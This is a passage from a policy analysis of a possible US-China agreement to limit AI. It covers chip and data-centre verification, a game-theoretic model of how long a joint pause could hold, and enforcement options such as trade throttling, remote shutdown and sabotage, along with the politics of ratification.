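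The idea that countries need a disaster before they reach an agreement has more support. The US-Soviet hotline and the partial test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, as saying that concrete cooperation "might also need some accident or crisis". An author interviewed by The Wire China recalls that friends in the Biden administration blamed their difficulties on China having no "muscle memory" of the Cuban crisis. But on a tour of Chinese AI institutes and companies, the author found that people raised AI safety unprompted.

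Arms control can become possible without a crisis. In her 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible because a rival becomes less certain what that country will do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, while the Americans were still unsure of him. Trump's term ends in January 2029, which may give Beijing a reason either to reach a deal with him before then or to wait for his successor.

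How much the wider relationship has to improve remains in dispute. In July Jeremie Harris said that a treaty with China might have to be on the table, and Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* welcomed this as a sign that hawks who understand the dangers of AI will come to favour agreements. But it argues that narrow deals between hostile powers will not be enough and that the two countries need a broader reconciliation. Cold War history suggests that reconciliation need not come first, since Washington and Moscow signed their first missile limits while arming opposite sides in the Vietnam War. That history better supports the weaker requirement in Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that both governments must at least be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter.

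## Whether cheating could be detected

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to check on an industry that the other wanted to keep private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this task into four questions, adapting a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material.

1. Did the declared computing happen as the developer described it?
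2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do something undeclared?
4. Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

A cheater would exploit whatever inspectors were worst at checking, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on university computers and eventually personal ones.

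### Counting new chips

Inspectors could start at the factories, because so few companies can make AI chips. The supply chain relies on TSMC and ASML, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that inspectors record every AI chip when it leaves the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today and expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain impractical for the next few years. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's records.

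The checks officials already use come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that American officials, exporters or outside auditors could carry out within about a year. The simplest traces a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. The paper rates this check's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and many chips pass through distributors and small resellers. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless Nvidia knows the reseller plans to divert them.

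Visits to data centres work better but cost more, and they can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who meets the inspectors and making sure the equipment runs. They also rate highly the untried idea of asking a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip.

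A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays, and the method cannot locate a chip that is still in a warehouse. Nvidia's H100 already contains suitable security hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

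The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has outdated technology and a small budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not be enough. All of these checks apply to buyers of American technology. A treaty would need some of them to apply to the United States too, so that Chinese inspectors could count the chips going into American data centres.

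### Visiting declared data centres

At a declared site, inspectors would check a random sample of the chips the owner had reported. If one chip in a hundred at a large site were missing or fake, checking 300 would reveal at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras designed to reveal tampering could monitor the site between visits. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check sites for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

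Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), drew on nuclear inspection because it had faced similar problems. Inspectors had to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-resourced opponents and account for dual-use items across whole countries. According to the study, governments would probably accept only less costly inspection for AI because AI security was a low priority for them, though this might change as the risks grew.

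Some practices from nuclear agreements would transfer easily to an AI agreement. Host officials accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the information could have been used to target them. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors, so an AI agreement would probably rely on spying as well as inspections.

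### What the chips are computing

An accurate count of chips does not show how the chips are being used. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could be used to answer all four questions if fully developed.

| Layer | What it would reveal | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Only in weak versions | Owners may have to replace existing chips |
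| Taps on the network between chips | Samples of the data that chips exchange | No | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and heat sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Whether the declared work explains all the computing | No | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
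| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Whatever spying can uncover | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of how chips are used, because each chip would sign a record of its own work. Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted from outsiders while a program uses it. Ansari notes that current versions on AI chips do not protect work spread across many chips, such as frontier training. They also may not be secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. If the chips in use turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

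Inspectors can check declared work without relying on the developer's own chips by re-running parts of it. The developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals on computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. They then compare the computing the declared work needed with the electricity the site used.

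Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares work for the month that needs only 8,000 of them. The other 2,000 could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in that month, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train R1. The measurements therefore have to be accurate. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent error would leave 5,000 chips unaccounted for, and those 5,000 could match R1's training in nine days.

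Software can also estimate, from power use and network traffic, whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to fool it.

Methods that rely on people need much less preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. But colleagues do not decide independently. A huge number of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI could also reduce the number of witnesses by taking over engineering work.

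Because the layers of verification differ, one could catch a violation that another missed. Suppose each had a 40 percent chance of catching a given violation. Six independent layers would catch it 95 percent of the time. Only the three that rely on people are ready, and they would catch it 78 percent of the time if they were independent. But a police state that silenced whistleblowers could also coach the staff whom inspectors interviewed, so these layers could fail together. If they always did, the chance of catching the violation would be 40 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much detection depends on the technical layers.

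Ansari classifies 20 hardware verification methods by readiness and concludes that the ones a treaty most needs, such as meters inside chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely. If work started in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the 2029 agreement in Plan A. The rollout might go faster, because compute is growing so quickly that new chips soon supply most of the total.

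Funders have put little money into developing monitoring methods. Baker and colleagues found that one leading design received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that funders announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware methods in general. Cheaper monitoring could decide whether an agreement is possible, since *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cooperation holds only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

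Even perfect monitoring could show only whether countries were following the rules as written. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, while there is no comparable way to show in advance that an AI model will do harm. An agreement would probably have to limit something inspectors can count, as a stand-in for danger.

### How limits on training operations erode

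Most proposals for limiting AI count the arithmetic operations used in training. Inspectors can estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. A thousand H100s, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling. MIRI's is 10²⁴ operations, another is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but does not ban them.

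A fixed cap on training operations allows better models every year because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations will allow models that once took *C* × *g*ᵗ operations to train. If efficiency triples each year, for example, then after three years a cap of 10²⁵ operations will allow models that once took 27 times as many, or 2.7 × 10²⁶.

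Nobody knows precisely how fast training is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. That range implies a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. After three years, a model trained within the 10²⁵-operation cap could match one that once took 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow end of the range, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ at the fast end. The estimate covers models released up to 2023, so it would miss any recent speed-up from AI that helps with research.

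Governments could lower the cap as efficiency improved, but they would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips. The table assumes that efficiency triples each year and a training run lasts 100 days.

| Cap today | H100s needed to reach it | Equivalent cap after three years | H100s needed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 120 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,200 | 3.7 × 10²³ | about 40 |
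| 10²⁷ | about 120,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | about 4,300 |

Adaptation and distillation are also problems. Ansari notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it, and that a developer can distil a smaller model from a larger one it never released. A treaty could count some of this compute, and MIRI's draft separately limits further training of existing models.

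### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for the building. In one study, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites have cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and their electricity use does not stand out either. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that inspectors could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect.

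Of the caps in the table, only 10²⁷ operations is high enough that a training run at the cap would normally need a site large enough for satellites to find. If training kept getting three times as efficient each year, then after a little over two years an equally capable model could be trained in 100 days on fewer than 10,000 chips. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could also run for longer than 100 days, and in a year it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the 10²⁵ cap.

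Sites are harder to find when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips. This partly supports Fithian's view that a project on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would be very hard to hide. But under a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, a far smaller site could be enough for a serious violation.

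The estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Developers can also spread a training run across several places. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep pace with the most advanced ones. Satellites would do little to detect such a project, but more people would probably know about it.

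### Plan A's estimate of hidden chips

Plan A assumes that the two governments will find 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips. Outsiders can so far account for far fewer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has confirmed sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for.

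Governments could do better, because they can order companies to declare their chips and check the answers against sales records. Smuggling is a relatively small gap. The $3 billion of chips that may have reached China through Malaysia would be about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or half a percent of the world's total. Other routes would add to that.

But a worldwide percentage does not show which country is hiding chips. If China hid 1.5 percent of the world's chips, that would be about 300,000 chips, more than a quarter of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to it. Inspectors could meet Plan A's target while missing a large part of China's capacity. The United States has far more chips, so 300,000 would be a much smaller share of its total.

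If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year for three years, the total would be about 36 times as large, and 1.5 percent of it would equal about 11 million of today's chips. The other side's declared chips would greatly outnumber those 11 million, but that would help less during the pause that Plan A schedules for 2035. But a million chips that nobody can trace today would be only about 0.14 percent of the larger total. Plan A's figure is therefore plausible if governments start registering new chips well before 2029, and much less plausible if they wait for the agreement.

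### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers created about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so its chip limits alone would not prevent such work.

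Small experiments are not always enough, however, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and several of the most important advances have a different effect at large scale. Scher therefore suggests checking training runs on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret discovery would be much less valuable if using it at scale gave it away. These checks would not help if the cheat also had a large hidden data centre.

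Scher lists 28 ways to check or discourage banned research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. The American securities regulator is one model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer informants and their families asylum. International inspectors could search suspected sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already request such searches, but none ever has.

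Known laboratories would be easier to watch. Full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and AI companies could host them too. Software could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would reveal less of the code than human review would. Inspectors would still have to check that the software received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

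Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If efficiency gains fell in proportion, then even at 10 percent, a cap on training would take ten years to erode as much as it would now in one. The gains might fall by less, because the few people who kept going could be the most determined, and the easiest discoveries come early.

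AI could undermine a research ban by doing the research itself. Today a secret project needs experts, who could reveal it. If AI systems could do all the work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Inspectors could check whether AI models on monitored chips were doing banned research, but the research takes so few chips that nearly all chips would need monitoring.

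### Checking without exposing secrets

Some checks reveal much more sensitive information than others. The location of a data centre and the number of chips inside it are relatively safe to share. Network taps, re-runs of training and records from inside chips can expose a model's weights, code and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Power sensors reveal less, although they would show when a site was busiest. Interviews can expose research plans unless both governments agree on the questions beforehand.

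Baker and colleagues propose doing the sensitive checks in a small computing centre that both countries guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The host would control what left the room, and could limit it to a yes or no for each test. A hundred such answers carry at most 100 bits, while a model with a trillion weights typically takes up about 8 trillion bits. A small leak could still matter, though, if it told an enemy which data centre supported a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a simpler version, using Confidential Computing to run private safety tests with Anthropic.

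The monitoring equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use the same simple, published designs, and that each be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices. They also suggest using AI auditors, which could investigate more flexibly than fixed tests and have their memory erased by the host afterwards. They don't know when such auditors will be reliable enough.

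Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Exempting them would give a country an obvious place to cheat, while full inspections could reveal its war plans to a rival. Inspectors might measure only power use there, to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. That would keep the content of the work secret but give weaker evidence than re-running the computations.

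China would have particular reason to object to chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Ansari warns that such remote control would give chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power that others would not accept. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip, and the company denied that the chip had them. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which each country would license its own chips and the other could see the licences but not block them.

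## What would make an agreement last

Detecting a breakout helps only if the other country still has time to respond and would choose to. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies both conditions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two countries that pause frontier development together. He finds that the pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if neither country cheats.

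### How Gan's model works

In Gan's example, one country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. Each can keep the agreed pause or secretly advance, which gives four outcomes. Both governments score these outcomes alike.

| Outcome for one government | Score |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

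In these scores, survival is worth 1 to a government, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 percent chance of getting 3, minus 0.2, for a score of 2.5. A successful breakout brings an 80 percent chance of getting all 5, minus 0.8, for a score of 3.2.

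This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Suppose inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, and the other country has a response window of *w* months. The chance that inspectors don't find a secret programme in time is e⁻ᵐʷ. If they do, the other country restarts its own development and both end up with 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ on average, compared with 2.5 for keeping the pause. It stops being the better choice once the chance of escaping detection falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383.

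Monitoring also has to cost each government no more than it gains from the pause. It costs each of them 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month, and the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. The response window then has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost more than either country gains from the pause.

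A long enough window makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A government that expects its rival to race will still race.

### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower is only six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

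The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it crosses the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | How fast inspectors must find a breakout, on average | Score after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
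| 0 | 12 months | within 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | within 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | within 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | within 15 months | 0.70 |

At month 18, both governments still prefer the pause to racing, which scores 1.0, but by month 24 neither does. Cooperation is possible until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible until month 31.8, when the planned three-year pause would be so close to ending that development would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, so they could never start. If the leader needed two months to respond by restarting its development, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9.

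Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the argument. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The six-month lag has better support, because ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a similar lag of six or seven months. The dates are therefore weak evidence of how long a real pause would last. The shrinking of the window is a more robust result, because it requires only that compute keeps growing. Governments could slow that growth directly by limiting new training chips, as the proposal for inference-only chips would do.

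The example may be too optimistic, because monitoring that barely deters cheating still lets a breakout succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to reduce this to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would use resources worth 5.2, more than three times the value of the pause. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from exposing secrets.

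In another respect the model may be too pessimistic, because it treats a follower that overtakes the frozen leader as having won a decisive advantage. In Gan's simulation, though, a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken for a few months matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

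An agreement could also last longer if both countries promised to do the same safety research and inspectors checked this too, because a joint pause would then be safer and worth more to both. In the example, this moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### When the rivals are equal

A country that relies less on copying can break out faster, because its progress does not slow as the gap closes. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, catching up from the start of the pause would take it 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

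If the United States and China have equal AI capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheated ahead, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive.

| How alike the rivals are | Window at the start | Last month when cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with much less compute | 12 months | 18.9 |
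| Follower six months behind, with equal compute | 4.4 months | never |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 12.4 |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | never |

An agreement that let China catch up might be fairer, and Beijing would be more willing to sign as an equal, but each government would have less time to react if the other cheated. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even if the two countries were level, so verification research matters most if the gap is closing.

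Conversely, if the leader in the model could expect 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat. The limit would fall to month 10.8.

### Restarting development

In Gan's model, if one country breaks the pause, the other punishes it by resuming development. This threat is credible only if racing is better for the deceived country than letting the cheat win. In the example it is, with a payoff of 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. But if a race by both countries had more than a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, with the other inputs unchanged, the deceived country would do better to stay paused. A government's threat to resume therefore becomes less credible the more it fears superintelligence.

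Gan finds the same problem when he puts the AI Futures Project's risk estimates into his model. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race with about an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research makes racing less dangerous over time, so the leader's threat to race if the follower cheats becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

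Restarting AI development in response to a violation damages nothing in the other country, so it is less likely than other responses to start a war. But it requires companies to keep their researchers and chips ready during the pause, which could also let them break the agreement quickly.

A reader of the Plan A announcement raised a different objection. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that China would not try. The reader replied that China might gain simply because the agreement slowed the United States, whether or not the secret project succeeded. This would hold if China faced no penalty for undetected cheating, but if China were caught, the United States would restart its AI development and China would lose the benefits of the agreement.

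A harsher response to cheating would make an agreement last longer. If the payoff for a side caught cheating were 0 instead of 1.0, putting that number into Gan's formulas would lower the critical window from 6.89 to about 4.4 months, and cooperation would be possible until about month 31. But if that side thought there was only an even chance that its rival would carry out the threat, the limit would be about month 26, and if it didn't believe the threat at all, the harsher punishment might add nothing.

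### Throttling trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States has to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI industry to get a mutual deal. The phrase "Trade Throttling for Pacing" in the title suggests that Washington would ease the throttling if both countries slowed down. The same threat could help enforce a deal, and Washington could extend it beyond chips to other trade.

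Washington's recent behaviour makes the wider threat hard to believe. In April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 147.6 percent, and China blocked shipments of rare earths that carmakers and electronics companies need, according to The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up* (2026). Trump backed down, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports, and the two sides agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) says the administration then imposed no new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. A breakout in AI would be a far more serious offence, but retaliating would hurt the United States just as much. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options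 To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

Throttling chips alone is more credible, since the United States has already restricted them for years, but it can still be slow. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bessent pushed for months for a rule like the one on remote access to chips, while other advisers resisted and China kept getting chips indirectly. The rule was issued only after the scandal over Jensen Huang. A similar delay after a breakout could use up most of a seven-month window.

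Cutting off new chips also does nothing about the chips a country already has. In Gan's calibration, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Throttling is therefore more useful for getting a country to sign, because throttling then has years to take effect, than for stopping a breakout already under way.

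The threat also needs something to cut off, which licensed sales to inspected data centres would provide.

Economic pressure has sometimes led to war. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, most of which came from America, and within months Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that if China no longer depended on the American economy, its leaders would have less to lose by invading Taiwan. Carrying out a broad economic threat would therefore weaken one of the restraints on Beijing, so Washington should keep some measures in reserve.

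### Data centres that can be disabled

Plan A relies on data centres that can be disabled. Disabling them would take compute away from a party that cheats, whereas restarting AI development would only be an attempt to stay ahead of it. Chips might need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, or inspectors might be able to shut off a site's power or network equipment.

Such a threat is fairly credible because carrying it out is easy, reversible and requires no bombing. But it reaches only the chips inspectors know about. If China had hidden 300,000 of its 1.12 million chips, disabling the rest would leave it with 27 percent of its compute. The secret project could continue, but China could not run many copies of whatever the project built, and its ordinary AI industry would stop.

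Each side might want to use the shutdown switch first. A government planning a breakout could begin by disabling its rival's data centres, and a government that wrongly suspected a breakout could do the same out of fear. Hospitals, banks and armed forces might by then depend on those sites, so the other side could treat a shutdown as an attack. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making a shutdown affect both countries equally, or by stopping only training while existing models kept running. They could also require a few days' notice, but that would give a cheating government time to move its work.

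China would also have to trust the equipment. After its dispute with Nvidia over alleged shut-off functions, it would probably insist that both countries have the same powers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, describe a deterrent that needs no agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through AI, for fear that it will either succeed or lose control of the technology. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

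The threat would escalate in stages. A rival would first spy, then covertly damage training runs through cyber attacks, then openly attack the chips or power plants, and might finally bomb the data centres. To reduce the danger, the paper recommends that governments make the stages clear to each other and build large data centres away from cities.

Covert sabotage is a credible threat because governments already do it, but it may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. Sabotaging a training run would not destroy what the researchers had learned, and work could resume elsewhere from a copy of the model. *Against racing to AGI*, which Gan cites, also cautions that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

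Open attacks would do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is much harder to believe. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, before its first bomb test, but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could.

Critics of the proposal also doubt that rivals would know when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas no clear event marks the point at which AI research becomes a bid for domination. Jason Ross Arnold worries in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government could miss a real project or attack a harmless one.

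These objections are strong when no agreement exists. Inspections and declared training runs would give a government better evidence of a breakout and a clearer rule about what counts as one. Sabotage might then be a plausible last resort, although knowing exactly where a rival's data centres were would also make them easier to attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if a rival about as strong as the United States started a preventive war out of fear, the war would probably be extremely damaging. To make such a war less likely, the paper recommends that Washington give up some of its ability to overpower its adversaries. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. A government that did this with AI would lose leverage, but its rivals would have less reason to strike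 first.

### Ratification and withdrawal

A new US president who dislikes an agreement could end it, even if it is well designed. How easily they could do so depends partly on whether it is a treaty, an agreement backed by Congress or one that a president made alone.

The table shows what each route would require from January 2027. Its seat numbers come from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and supports strict AI rules. He reports that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026.

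| Form | Approval needed | Republican votes needed if all Democrats agree | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | 11 senators | Presidents claim they can withdraw alone |
| Agreement backed by an act of Congress | Both houses, with 60 senators in practice, and the president | 4 senators | A president might withdraw, but the act would remain law until Congress repealed it |
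| Executive agreement | The president | None | The next president could drop it on taking office |

A president might not be able to make an AI agreement without Congress. A provision dating from 1961 bars the United States from accepting militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments except through a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the provision would cover a limit on training AI models. It would be more likely to cover a limit on military AI, such as the understanding Bessent announced in Shenzhen, if that limit became binding.

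Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty, a later president might withdraw from it alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since left other treaties on their own. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, although no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

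Domestic law is probably harder to abandon than an international agreement. If Congress required developers to declare their training runs and admit inspectors, a president who disliked the agreement would still have to enforce those rules or openly neglect them. Companies would also have built their plans around the rules. Any law can fail if officials stop enforcing it, but that takes longer than announcing a withdrawal.

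The longer an agreement has to last, the more protection it needs against a later president abandoning it. A 19-month pause beginning in January 2027 would end in August 2028, before Trump leaves office, so it could rest on his word. Plan A would run from 2029 to about 2040 and would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

### The new Congress and public opinion

The new Congress is more likely than the old one to limit AI, but it can't negotiate with Beijing, and Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks that would be hard unless the bill were too weak to do much good.

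A treaty would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators, but Trump would be the one asking for them. The Senate approved Richard Nixon's treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2 and Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5, but Barack Obama's New START by only 71 to 26. More Republican senators opposed the Democratic president's treaty, so one that Trump signed might have a better chance than one signed by a Democratic successor.

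Without Trump's support, Congress could still do some of the preparatory work for an agreement. Wiblin expects broad support for requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft, and perhaps for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. Congress could add such measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. It could also question company staff under oath.

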